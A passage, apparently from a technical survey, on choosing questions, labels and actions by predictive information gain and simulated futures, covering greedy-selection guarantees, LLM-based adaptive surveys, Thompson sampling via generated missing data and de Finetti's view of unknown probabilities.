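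Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the two kinds of gain on a simulated problem with two classes and a limit of 50 labels. BALD did worse as the pool of unlabelled inputs grew. With 100,000 inputs, it was much less accurate than random selection, because a large pool contains more extreme inputs and BALD tends to select them. EPIG did not have this problem. On three standard data sets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings), EPIG matched or beat BALD with both a random forest and a neural network.

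EPIG's advantage was largest when most of the pool was irrelevant. One test was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the labeller marked every other digit as "neither". BALD doesn't account for the fact that the difference between a 3 and an 8 is irrelevant to this task. EPIG kept most of its advantage when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, so it may not need an exact description of the future task.

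Parameter gain is still a reasonable choice if the forecaster doesn't know what she will have to predict. For normal linear models and a family of lifetime models, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the best design for learning about the parameter with the best design for prediction. The first lost relatively little predictive information, while the second lost much more information about the parameter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise describes BALD as useful but suboptimal when the goal is prediction.

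### The guarantee for choosing greedily

The selection loop is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without accounting for later ones. To find the best set of five questions from 20 candidates, a forecaster would have to compare 15,504 sets. The greedy method evaluates at most 20 questions in each round.

A theorem that George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher published in 1978 limits how much this shortcut can lose. Let f(S) be the expected gain from asking every question in a set S. The theorem assumes that f never falls when a question is added, which is always true of expected information gain under coherent forecasts. It also assumes that f is submodular, which is the mathematical term for diminishing returns. For any question x that is in neither set,

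$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(R\cup\{x\})-f(R)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq R.$$

This means that a question adds at least as much to a short list as to a longer list that contains the short one. Under these assumptions, choosing k questions greedily gives at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the gain from the best k questions. For four questions this is 68%, and for any number it is at least $1-1/e$, or 63%.

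The proof is based on the gap between the greedy list's gain and the gain from the best list of k questions. Adding all k of the best questions to the greedy list would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one alone sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The next greedy choice does at least as well, so each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains.

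The two-type example shows diminishing returns. Question 1 provides 0.173 bits about the target and 0.531 bits about the type. A second question that works just like it adds only 0.043 bits about the target and 0.211 bits about the type.

For information about the parameter, diminishing returns follow from the answers being independent given θ. After the answers $Y_S$ to an earlier set of questions, the gain from question x is

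$$I(\theta;Y_x\mid Y_S)=H(Y_x\mid Y_S)-H(Y_x\mid\theta).$$

The noise term on the right doesn't depend on which questions came earlier, and the entropy term can only fall as the set S grows, so the difference can't rise. This proof doesn't work when the goal is to predict a target set Z rather than learn the parameter. The second term becomes $H(Y_x\mid Z,Y_S)$, which can also fall as S grows, so the difference may rise.

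### Two hidden bits

Suppose a person has two hidden traits, a and b. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and she answers truthfully. The forecaster can ask about a, about b, or about whether they differ. The table shows the expected information gain, in bits, for three possible goals.

| Goal | Ask a | Ask whether they differ | Ask a and b | Ask a and whether they differ |
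|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a and b differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predict a and b, joint entropy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Predict a and b, summed marginal entropy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the first goal, suppose we can't ask the direct question. Learning only a or only b doesn't help, because the other trait is still equally likely to match it or not. Once we know both, we know whether they match. The second question therefore provides more information than the first, which violates the assumption of diminishing returns.

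The greedy method can then do badly. Suppose two other questions each give 0.01 bits of information about whether the traits differ. A greedy forecaster with two questions to ask picks one of these first, because asking about a or b alone has no expected gain. That is still true after she hears the answer, so she picks the other weak question next. She ends with at most 0.02 bits, while asking about both a and b would have given her 1 bit. Her gain is at most 2% of the best possible, far below the 63% guarantee.

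The other two goals have the same targets but measure the gain differently. As in the earlier example of the tax cut and gun control, learning whether the traits differ lowers the joint entropy by 1 bit but leaves the sum of the marginal entropies unchanged. Asking about trait *a* next reveals both traits and lowers the sum by 2 bits, whereas asking about *a* first would have lowered it by only 1. The reduction in joint entropy therefore has diminishing returns in this example, but the reduction in the sum does not.

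The guarantee holds for joint entropy here because these two targets contain everything there is to know about the person. More generally, it holds if the answers to the candidate questions are independent of one another given the answers to the targets. A long and varied target set comes closer to meeting this condition because it reveals more of the parameter.

### Planning ahead

The theorem also compares only fixed lists of questions and averages the gain over possible answers. A forecaster who chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can do better than any fixed list.

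Suppose a treatment's success depends on one blood marker for half of all patients and on a second marker for the other half. A genetic test shows which marker matters for a given patient. Each marker is positive half the time, and the treatment works if the relevant one is positive. The genetic test alone provides no information about whether the treatment will work, while the first marker alone provides 0.189 bits. A greedy doctor, who picks the most informative test at each step, therefore measures a marker first. Whichever remaining test she does second, her expected total is 0.5 bits. No fixed pair of tests does better, so her choice is optimal by the theorem's standard. But a doctor who starts with the genetic test and then measures the relevant marker gains the full bit, because she then knows whether the treatment will work.

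Wang and colleagues use the theorem to justify greedy selection, and they also test a method that looks ahead. This method takes the questions with the highest immediate gains and simulates several possible continuations for each, choosing later questions greedily. It then selects the question whose continuations have the largest average gain. A question with almost no immediate gain, such as the genetic test, would reach the simulation stage only if the list of candidates was short.

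Their guarantee assumes that the trained model shows diminishing returns, and they acknowledge that training errors may break this assumption. (The appendix reverses the inequality when stating it, but the proof uses the correct direction.) As evidence, they note that the model's loss on the target questions falls by less with each further question. But a method that picks the most useful questions first will usually produce this pattern anyway, so it is weak support for an assumption about every possible set of questions.

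### Questioning one person at a time

Wang and colleagues tested their system on a game of Twenty Questions, opinion polls and student assessment. For the game, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 1,200 questions about each of 800 objects. The polls contained 1,498 political questions, and the student data contained 938 mathematics questions from an online tutoring service. For each data set, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the answers for 70% of the people or objects and kept 15% for the final test.

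Each of the 10,000 trials used one person or object that the model had not seen in training, with 20 candidate questions and five targets. The researchers compared the system with the original Llama model, using randomly chosen questions. They also compared it with a version fine-tuned to learn from examples, using questions chosen because their wording was similar to that of the targets.

The full system predicted best on all three data sets. After four questions, it predicted 60% of the poll answers correctly, compared with 50% for the similarity method and 41% for the original model. On the mathematics questions, the figures were 68%, 63% and 60%. Its accuracy and confidence both rose with more questions. The similarity method did not always improve with more questions, perhaps because a question worded like the target often repeats information the system already has.

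These comparisons change both the model and the method of choosing questions, so they don't show how much the choice of questions contributes. To measure that, Wang and colleagues ran their own fine-tuned model with random, greedy and look-ahead selection. Greedy selection always beat random, and look-ahead always beat both.

Choosing questions well helped most when people gave unusual answers. For the game and the student data, the relative improvement over random selection was more than ten times as large on target questions where less than 30% of the population shared the person's answer as it was on all target questions. For the polls, it was five times as large. A forecaster can already predict a typical student's answers from the population average, but she needs well-chosen questions to discover that a particular student struggles with something most students find easy.

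The scores for rare answers are best read together with the overall scores, because a system that always predicted the minority answer would also do well on questions selected this way but badly on the rest. The small improvement across all questions shows that Wang and colleagues' system was not just predicting the minority answer every time.

Information gain was useful only with a suitable model. In the Twenty Questions game, choosing three questions by information gain instead of at random lowered the original Llama model's accuracy on rare answers by almost 15%. The accuracy of the version fine-tuned to learn from examples barely improved. A model that forecasts poorly also gives poor estimates of how much information an answer would provide, so choosing the question with the highest estimate tends to select one with a large estimation error.

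Accuracy also depended on the number of candidates to choose from and the size of the model. On the polls, it rose from 59.3% with 10 candidates to 60.7% with 25. In the game, accuracy after four questions was 52% with GPT-2, 61% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 74% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Choosing whom to ask

Survey organisations often have to decide whom to contact as well as what to ask. Ding and colleagues address both decisions. In each round, their system picks one question and puts it to a limited share of the respondents.

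The language model chooses the question with the largest total expected gain across all respondents. The system uses a second model, a graph neural network, to choose whom to ask. This model represents people, demographic groups and possible answers as points in a network, and links each person to her groups and the answers she has given. From these links it learns a numerical description of each person, so that people who would probably answer alike have similar descriptions. The system clusters people by these descriptions and questions the person at the centre of each cluster. It then predicts everyone else's answer to the same question and adds these predictions to their histories before the next round.

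The tests used the collection of opinion polls that Wang and colleagues had used, the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES) on American political attitudes, and Twin-2K, a survey of economic preferences and personality. The strongest alternatives used the language model to choose questions, as in the earlier study, but had no graph.

The full system was the most accurate on all three surveys. On the CES, when it could question 10% of respondents per round, it was 17.1% more accurate than the best alternative after one round and 12.6% more accurate after four. These are relative gains, so a 17.1% gain would raise 60% accuracy to about 70%. The lead was largest at the start, when the other methods had real answers from only a tenth of the respondents and little basis for predicting the rest.

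Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Filling in the missing answers made the largest difference, and accuracy rose only modestly over the rounds without it. When the system did fill them in, choosing questions by information gain was consistently better than choosing at random, and this advantage grew over time.

The choice of respondents mattered much less on average, but it mattered a great deal for some people. The table shows accuracy on the CES after four rounds. The hardest respondents are those whose own answers most improved the predictions about them in a separate test.

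| Respondents questioned per round | Method of choosing them | Everyone | Hardest 10% | Hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| 30% | Random | 78.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| 30% | Graph | 79.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| 50% | Random | 79.3% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| 50% | Graph | 80.1% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| All | – | 80.6% | 86.1% | 90.9% |

The system reached 76% accuracy without questioning anyone, because it had each person's demographic details, including party and ideology. Questioning everybody in every round added less than five percentage points. Choosing respondents with the graph instead of at random added less than one point, so the large lead over the other methods probably came mainly from the filled-in answers. For the hardest 5%, though, the graph added more than ten points at the 50% budget. This group is defined so that its members benefit from being questioned,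 but that doesn't guarantee that one way of choosing respondents will beat another.

Planning several rounds ahead brought little benefit. Ding and colleagues took the ten best questions in each round and simulated three continuations for each. With 10% of respondents questioned, accuracy over everyone was 48.5% with planning and 48.8% without. For the hardest 5%, accuracy was 33.6% with planning and 32.2% without, but with 50% of respondents questioned, it was 54.2% with planning and 56.1% without. These differences may be noise, since the figures are averages over five trials. Wang and colleagues had found that looking ahead always helped, but they averaged over many more trials and did not feed predicted answers back into the history. Three continuations per question may also be too few to separate questions whose expected gains are nearly equal.

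The paper contains two theorems on greedy selection, and both assume diminishing returns. If the system picks the best combination of question and respondents in each round, its total gain is at least 43% of the maximum. If it first picks the question that would be best if everyone answered, and then the best respondents for that question, the guarantee depends on a further constant η between 0 and 1:

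$$\frac{\text{greedy gain}}{\text{best gain}}\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-2\eta}}{2}.$$

When only a few people answer, the constant η measures how good the question chosen for everyone is compared with the best question for those few. The guarantee is 32% if η is 0.5, and only 9% if η is 0.1. The constant would be low if some questions were very informative about a small group and useless for the rest.

Neither theorem quite covers the system in the experiments. The theorems assume that the respondents chosen are those who bring the largest gain, but the system questions the people at the centres of clusters. It also measures gain by summed marginal entropy, which need not have diminishing returns, as in the example of the two hidden bits.

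### A later trial on tables

Frey (2026) tested predictive information gain on a different problem in *When, Where, How*. A researcher has a table in which most rows lack a label, such as whether a customer left, and must decide which labels to pay for. The forecasts came from TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. To test a hypothetical label, the program adds the row with that label to the model's input and reads the new forecasts for the target rows, without retraining.

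These models don't satisfy the martingale condition exactly, so Frey uses the previous section's correction for false gains, which starts from the entropy of the average later forecast.

The trial covered 20 standard data sets. Each run started with one labelled row per class and added ten labels at a time, usually up to 100. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With TabICL, information gain had the highest average final score, 0.578, compared with 0.549 for a "hybrid" rule that spreads labels across the most uncertain rows. It beat the hybrid rule on 15 of the 20 data sets, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

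The hybrid rule led for about the first 40 labels, and information gain overtook it at around 60. Averaged over the whole run, there was no clear difference between them. Frey's explanation for the early lead is that with very few labels, the model's forecasts contain too little information to guide the choice. Another possible reason is that the program picks the ten rows with the highest individual gains. Some of these may be near-duplicates, and labeling all of them would add little more information than labeling one.

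A much simpler rule did almost as well. It finds the target rows where the model's predictions are least certain and labels the most similar row available for each. Its final score was not significantly different from that of information gain, and on the larger data sets it took 18 seconds per run instead of 145. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which predictions matter rather than from calculating the gain exactly.

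Frey also checked whether the chosen labels helped only the model that chose them. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, scored 0.530 when trained on the labels chosen by information gain, 0.498 on labels it chose itself, and 0.487 on random ones.

Stopping each run when the expected gain fell below a threshold was hardly better than stopping all runs at the same fraction of their budget, even though the largest expected gain in a round fell from about 0.14 bits to 0.003 over a run.

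### Predicted answers and the trait behind them

All three trials scored predictions of answers or labels. This is the right test if the forecaster aims to predict how people will answer a survey. Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues also say they aim to learn about something latent, such as a student's skill or a group's political preferences, but neither study compared its results with a separate measurement of it. In the Twenty Questions game, the latent quantity is the object's identity. The researchers always knew the object, but they scored the system on its predicted answers rather than on whether it could name the object.

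A question can improve predictions of a respondent's other answers without measuring the trait of interest. Suppose half of all respondents agree with any statement they hear, while the other half answer according to their views, which are evenly split on every issue. A forecaster who wants to know a respondent's view on a tax cut first asks about an unrelated matter, and the respondent agrees. This raises the probability that the respondent agrees with everything from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that the respondent will endorse the tax cut from 3/4 to 5/6. On average, the unrelated question lowers the entropy of the answer about the tax cut by 0.074 bits. A trial that scores predicted answers would count the question as a success, even though it gives no information about the respondent's view of the tax cut.

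The questionnaire studies also used recorded answers. When the system chose a question, the program looked up the answer the person had already given, so the studies could not test whether people answer differently when an adaptive system changes the order of the questions. The studies also did not compare the system with conventional adaptive tests, which have long chosen questions by estimating a student's ability with an explicit statistical model. A direct comparison would give the same students both kinds of test and check the results against a long examination that neither system had used.

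## Choosing actions from simulated futures

A forecaster usually collects answers to help her make a decision, such as which treatment to give or whether to accept a bet. An answer is then worth only as much as it improves her decision, and the number of bits it provides can be a poor measure of that improvement.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

Suppose a forecaster with beliefs p about an unknown quantity Z must choose an action a, and her loss will be ℓ(a, Z). Following work by Morris DeGroot in 1962 and Philip Dawid in 1998, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines her uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action:

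$$h(p)=\min_a E_p[\ell(a,Z)].$$

Entropy and variance are both special cases. Suppose her action is to report a probability distribution q, and her loss is the surprise $\log_2(1/q(Z))$. Her expected loss is then

$$E_p\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(Z)}\right]=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Her best action is therefore to report what she believes, which makes the divergence D zero and leaves the entropy of her beliefs. If she must name a single number and her loss is the squared error, the expected loss is

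$$E_p[(a-Z)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Z)+(a-E_p[Z])^2.$$

The best number is the mean, and the remaining loss is the variance.

Many decisions fit neither case. If she only has to guess how a coin will land, her uncertainty is the probability of guessing wrong. After seven heads in ten tosses of a coin with a uniform prior, she guesses heads and is wrong with probability 1/3. One more toss would change her probability of heads to 9/13 or 8/13, and she would guess heads either way. On average, the extra toss lowers the entropy of the toss after it by 0.004 bits but leaves her chance of error at 1/3.

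The value of an observation is the expected fall in h, which statisticians call the expected value of sample information. For coherent forecasts it is never negative, because she can always ignore what she has seen. The hard part is choosing the loss, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that people often don't know which loss they should use.

### A bet with a trial toss

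Suppose someone offers the forecaster a bet on ten tosses of a coin. She wins one stake for each head and loses one for each tail, and she must bet on all ten tosses or none. She may watch one trial toss before she decides. The coin is one of the three from the earlier comparison: coin A is fair, coin B has either two heads or two tails with equal probability, and coin C has a bias with a uniform prior.

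If she gives heads a probability of p, the bet is worth 10(2p − 1) stakes to her. Without the trial toss, p is 1/2 for every coin and the bet is worth nothing. With coin C, a head raises p to 2/3 and the value of the bet to 3.33 stakes, and she declines the bet after a tail. Each result has probability 1/2, so the trial toss is worth 1.67 stakes. With coin B, a head means a certain win of 10 stakes, so the trial toss is worth 5 stakes. With coin A, it is worth nothing.

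The definition of h gives the same values if the loss is the shortfall from what someone who knew the bias would expect to win.

| | Coin A | Coin B | Coin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy of the ten tosses (bits) | 10 | 1 | 8.45 |
| Information from the trial about the ten tosses (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0.223 |
| Expected shortfall without the trial (stakes) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Expected shortfall after the trial (stakes) | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
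| Value of the trial (stakes) | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Joint entropy ranks the coins in the opposite order to the value of the trial. Information ranks them correctly but is not proportional to value. For coin C, one trial toss provides only 18% as much information about the ten tosses as knowing the bias would, but two thirds as much money.

A second trial toss of coin C gives a further 0.197 bits of information about the bias but doesn't change the expected value of the bet. Two heads have probability 1/3 and make the bet worth 5 stakes. After one head and one tail the bet is worth zero, and after two tails she declines it, so the expected value is still 1.67 stakes. A third toss raises it to 2. Information about the parameter has diminishing returns, but the value of observations may not, so a forecaster who stops when the next toss is worth nothing may stop too early.

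A full bit of information can be worthless. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely strains of an infection, and the same drug cures both. A test that identifies the strain removes one bit of uncertainty, but the doctor prescribes the same drug whatever the result. If one patient in a thousand has an allergy that would make the drug fatal, a test for the allergy removes only 0.011 bits on average but is worth far more.

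### Learning while acting

The trial toss was free and came before the bet. Often, though, each action brings both a reward and information about how good that action is. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and call the actions arms. They usually measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the reward of always taking the best action.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to balance reward and learning. The forecaster draws one value of the parameter for each action from her current beliefs and acts as if those values were true. Suppose seven of ten patients have recovered on an old drug and nobody has tried a new one. A doctor with uniform priors for both recovery rates gives the next patient the new drug if the value she draws for it is higher, which happens with probability 1/3. If the first three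 patients on the new drug fail to recover, that probability falls to 2.6%. A doctor who always chose the drug with the better forecast would keep using the old one as long as its forecast, now 2/3, stayed above the new drug's 1/2.

Under Thompson sampling, the probability of choosing an action equals the current probability that it is the best. But the method does not account for how many decisions remain. The doctor might give the new drug to her last patient, even though no later patient could benefit from what she learned.

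### Completing the table of outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, replace the draw of a parameter with simulated outcomes. Imagine a table with a row for each action and a column for each of T decisions. Each cell holds the outcome that the action would have on that occasion, and the forecaster sees only the cells for the actions she takes. At each decision she does the following:

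1. Copy the outcomes observed so far into an empty table.
2. Fill in the missing outcomes by predictive resampling.
3. Take the action whose row has the highest average reward.
4. Record the real outcome and discard the simulated ones.

If the predictive rule is correct, the completed table has the same distribution as the real one, given the history. The probability that she takes an action therefore equals the probability that its row in the real table has the highest average. This is Thompson sampling without a parameter. The argument needs only the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the outcomes are not exchangeable. The completed tables can also replace parameter draws in other bandit methods, such as one that ranks actions by a high quantile of their simulated averages.

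With K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per decision is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}.$$

The proof relates regret to information about which action is best. With Thompson sampling, the square of the expected regret on any decision is at most K/2 times the information the decision provides. All the decisions together can't provide more information than the entropy of the best action, which is at most ln K. The total regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\cdot\frac K2\cdot\ln K}$, and dividing by T gives the bound. For ten actions, the bound is 0.152 per decision after 500 decisions and 0.034 after 10,000.

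Background information can reduce the number of actions worth trying. In Cai and colleagues' main example, a website has new articles to recommend and can predict from the headlines which ones readers are likely to click. Under Thompson sampling, an article with less than a 1/T chance of being the best gets less than one recommendation on average. With 100 articles and 1,000 readers, the bound above is 0.48. If the headlines always leave ten plausible candidates, a second bound in the paper is 0.24.

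The method was tested on simulated problems with ten actions, where the experimenters knew the true prior. A small neural network trained on past cases simulated 500 outcomes for each action. The method's regret, averaged over 500 problems, was close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior and clearly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior.

### The cost of a wrong model

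Let $\ell(\hat p)$ be a trained model's expected log loss over one action's full sequence of T outcomes, and $\ell(p)$ the loss of the true distribution, both in nats. If the actions' outcomes are independent of one another and exchangeable over time, Cai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret per decision}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac K2\bigl[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p)\bigr]}.$$

The model's prediction loss on past cases is enough to limit the regret, even though the forecaster's choices will determine which outcomes she sees. This gives developers a clear reason to minimise that loss. The model doesn't have to be exchangeable or correspond to any prior.

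The bound is unlikely to give a useful number, though, because the losses add up over the whole sequence. An excess of 0.001 nats per forecast comes to 0.5 nats over 500 outcomes. With ten actions, the penalty is then 1.58, more than the largest possible regret of 1.

The penalty also doesn't shrink as T grows. The effect of a wrong prior fades when a forecaster only watches, as it did for the coin from a different mint, but if she chooses what to observe, a wrong prior can prevent her from collecting the data that would correct it. A doctor whose model is almost certain that a new drug is useless will rarely prescribe it, so she may never learn that it works. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which regret per decision stays constant as T grows, so a better proof could not remove the penalty in general.

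### Different actions for different people

A website with information about each reader may recommend different articles to different people. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case. The forecaster simulates the features of future readers as well as the missing outcomes. She then uses the completed table to fit a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each reader, and applies it to the current reader. She can use any fitting method, including one that limits how often the policy recommends a scarce product or that requires it to treat groups fairly.

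Let $X_{1:T}$ be the features of the readers, S the background information and $A^*_{1:T}$ the actions that the policy fitted to the real, complete table would choose for them. The bound becomes

$$\text{regret per decision}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{K\,H(A^*_{1:T}\mid X_{1:T},S)}{2T}}+\sqrt{2\bigl[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p)\bigr]},$$

where ℓ now adds up the losses for all the actions. The conditional entropy here measures uncertainty about the best choices rather than about the outcomes. Noise in readers' clicks contributes to it only to the extent that it leaves the best choices in doubt.

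This entropy is small if the policy has a simple form. Suppose a doctor must decide which of 500 patients to treat, and her policy is to treat everyone above some age. If all the ages differ, there are 501 ways to divide the patients, so the entropy is at most 9 bits. Without any restriction on the policy, it could be 500 bits. The first term of the bound is 0.11 with the age rule and 0.83 without it. But regret compares her policy only with the best policy of the chosen form. If age is a poor guide to who needs treatment, she can have low regret and still treat many of the wrong people.

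Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a problem based on headlines from a Microsoft news data set, averaging the results over 500 problems of each kind. Each problem had ten actions and 500 decisions. Completing the table gave lower regret than the five alternatives in both settings. Three of the alternatives used the same trained model but only its forecast for the next reward, so the advantage over them came from the simulation. The other two were standard methods that assume a linear relationship. They were not trained on past problems and did not use background information in the same way.

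### Acting on one-step forecasts

Several earlier methods simulate only one outcome for each action and choose the action with the best result. This saves computation, but a single simulated outcome varies because of both noise and the forecaster's ignorance. More data removes only the ignorance, so the noise keeps her choices random even after she has nothing left to learn.

Mittal and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of decisions. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of zero and the other gives a normally distributed reward whose mean is known to be negative. The forecaster should never choose the second arm, but she does so whenever its simulated reward is positive. If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, she chooses it on 16% of decisions and loses an average of 1 each time. After 1,000 decisions she has lost about 159, and the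 losses continue at the same rate. If she averaged a long run of simulated rewards instead, she would almost never choose the second arm.

Averaging many separate draws of the next outcome, without updating between them, causes the opposite problem because the average approaches the current forecast. The doctor in the earlier example would compare 1/2 with 2/3 and never try the new drug.

Mittal and colleagues also compared the one-step and multi-step methods in a test with two arms. Each arm's mean reward was drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. For the first arm, the mean and the noise both had a standard deviation of 0.5. For the second, the standard deviation was 0.9 for the mean and 0.1 for the noise. They trained a small transformer for each arm and used them in two versions of Thompson sampling, one that simulated a single reward per arm and one that averaged 100 successive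 simulated rewards. Over 1,000 trials of 100 decisions each, the multi-step version had up to 60% less regret.

The first arm illustrates the source of the difference. After 24 rewards from this arm, the exact Bayesian posterior for its mean has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single simulated reward has a standard deviation of 0.51, but the average of 100 simulated rewards has a standard deviation of 0.11, close to that of the posterior.

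The second test was active learning on inputs from 100 clusters. Outputs were strongly correlated within a cluster and only weakly correlated between clusters, and some clusters had much more noise than others. The one-step version chose the input whose next output had the largest simulated variance, so it tended to label inputs from noisy clusters. The multi-step version simulated 20 successive outputs at each input and averaged them. It repeated this 20 times and chose the input whose averages varied most. It reached the same prediction loss as the one-step version with almost ten times fewer labels.

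The size of that advantage depends on the unequal noise that the researchers built into the data. If every input were equally noisy, ranking inputs by the variance of one output would give the same order as ranking them by the variance of an average, apart from simulation error. The result for bandits is more general, because a one-step forecaster would keep choosing bad arms even if every arm were equally noisy.

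*From Predictions to Decisions*, the 2021 paper with the two coin forecasters, also argues that good decisions require joint forecasts. In the earlier collection, two thirds of the coins are two-headed and the rest are two-tailed. Suppose each forecaster bets one stake at even money on each of ten tosses per coin, choosing heads or tails each time. The first forecaster, who thinks that every toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, always bets on heads and wins an average of 3.33 stakes per coin. The second, who knows that each coin always lands the same way, bets on heads first and then on whatever the first toss showed, winning an average of 9.33 stakes per coin.

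That paper also gives a regret bound for imperfect models. According to Cai and colleagues, the bound covers only outcomes with two possible values and requires a particular conditional divergence to be small, which low prediction loss doesn't seem to ensure.

### Information that expires

Thompson sampling explores to learn about a parameter even if the parameter is about to change. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Before each new toss, there is a 99% chance that someone replaces the second coin with another from the bag.

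One toss reveals the second coin's type, but that coin is probably gone by the next toss. The forecaster should therefore always choose the first coin and earn 99 cents per toss. With Thompson sampling, she draws a two-headed coin from her beliefs about the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, and she chooses the second coin whenever she does. Liu and colleagues show that she earns at most 75 cents per toss. If she can choose from very many such coins and only 1% of the coins in the bag are two-headed, she earns at most 2 cents per toss, because she nearly always draws a two-headed coin for at least one of them.

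Methods that discount old observations or use only recent ones improve the estimate of the current coin, but they don't solve this problem, because the forecaster still uses tosses to learn about that coin.

Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which changes what the forecaster draws:

1. Simulate all future rewards of every action, starting with the next decision after this one.
2. Treat these simulated rewards as real, and compute the expected reward of each action now.
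3. Take the action with the highest expected reward.

For the second coin, even knowing every future toss would barely help predict the current one. If the next toss is a head, the probability that the current coin is two-headed is only 0.505. Also knowing the previous toss can raise this to at most 0.51. Both are far below 0.99, so the forecaster always chooses the first coin. If she had never tossed the second coin, she would start trying it only if the chance of replacement were below 2%. Under Thompson sampling, she would try it half the time at any replacement rate.

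In an exchangeable sequence the two methods are identical, because drawing an endless future is then equivalent to drawing the parameter.

Completing the outcome table, as Cai and colleagues do, also avoids the trap in this example if the table is long. The second coin's average over a long table is close to 50 cents, so its row is almost never the best. But that method is meant to find the best single action over the whole period, which is a poor goal if the best action changes from time to time.

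The regret bound for predictive sampling has the same form as the earlier ones, but replaces the entropy of the best action with the sum, over all decisions, of the information that each round of rewards gives about later rewards beyond what earlier rounds have given. For exchangeable rewards, this sum is the information that the first T rounds carry about the parameter. In smooth models it grows only logarithmically with T, so the bound on regret per decision falls towards zero. If the environment keeps changing, there is always more to learn, so the sum typically grows in proportion to T and the bound per decision stays constant.

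In simulations, predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues examined. The main difficulty with predictive sampling is computing the expected current reward given an endless simulated future. Liu and colleagues compute it exactly for one family of normal models and approximately for a family with yes-or-no rewards.

The forecaster also has to know how quickly the environment changes. A sequence model could learn this from past cases, but only if its training preserves the order of the observations. Shuffling the observations within each case, which is useful for exchangeable data, would remove the evidence about how long an observation stays informative.

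## What is lost when the parameter is left out

A forecaster may leave out the parameter because forecasts are easier to state and check. De Finetti had a stronger reason. He thought that nobody can have beliefs about an unknown probability, so leaving one out loses nothing. But people also use parameters to describe chances, physical constants and the effects of treatments, and some of these are hard to replace with forecasts.

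### De Finetti's case against unknown probabilities

De Finetti applied probability to any fact that somebody is uncertain about. In the 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability*, printed with notes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, his examples include the future, half-forgotten parts of the past, and even digits of π that anyone could compute with enough effort. But he rejected the idea of a probability that exists outside people's minds, which he put in the same class as the cosmic ether, fairies and witches.

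A forecaster can have beliefs about the unknown proportion of white and black balls in an urn because someone can open the urn and count them, but a coin has nothing inside to count. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, finds this contrast in *La prévision*, where de Finetti calls the usual definition of independent events with an unknown probability "nebulous and unsatisfactory".

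De Finetti replaced statements about a coin's bias, θ, with statements about its tosses. After seven heads in ten tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior is 27.3% sure that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7. To three decimal places, she assigns the same probability to the share of heads in the next million tosses falling in that range. An observer could settle a bet on that share by counting the heads.

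In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, Suppes traces this way of thinking to Giovanni Vailati, an Italian mathematician and pragmatist whom de Finetti admired. Vailati wrote in 1909 that to believe something is to expect certain experiences, so two assertions that lead us to expect exactly the same experiences are two ways of saying the same thing. De Finetti took his own example from physics, where people thought they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time until Einstein asked how anyone would check it with light signals.

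Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that many readers have misunderstood de Finetti's request for an "operational definition" of probability. On his reading, de Finetti wanted a way to measure opinions that people already hold, and did not mean that a belief is nothing more than a willingness to bet. Berkovitz also stresses that de Finetti gave probabilities only to verifiable events, a restriction that Berkovitz thinks almost all interpreters overlook.

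The restriction to verifiable events rules out beliefs about θ, but the representation theorem does not imply this restriction. De Finetti wrote in the preface that his view was not tied to any philosophical position. That is true of the theorem, which a believer in objective chance can accept in full, but the restriction is a philosophical position.

De Finetti still allowed the use of parameters. In the part of the preface printed in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he describes the theorem as a bridge between his approach and the older one. He accepts that the "objective" definitions of probability, although "useless per se", can serve as auxiliary devices within his theory.

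### The endless sequence is not observable either

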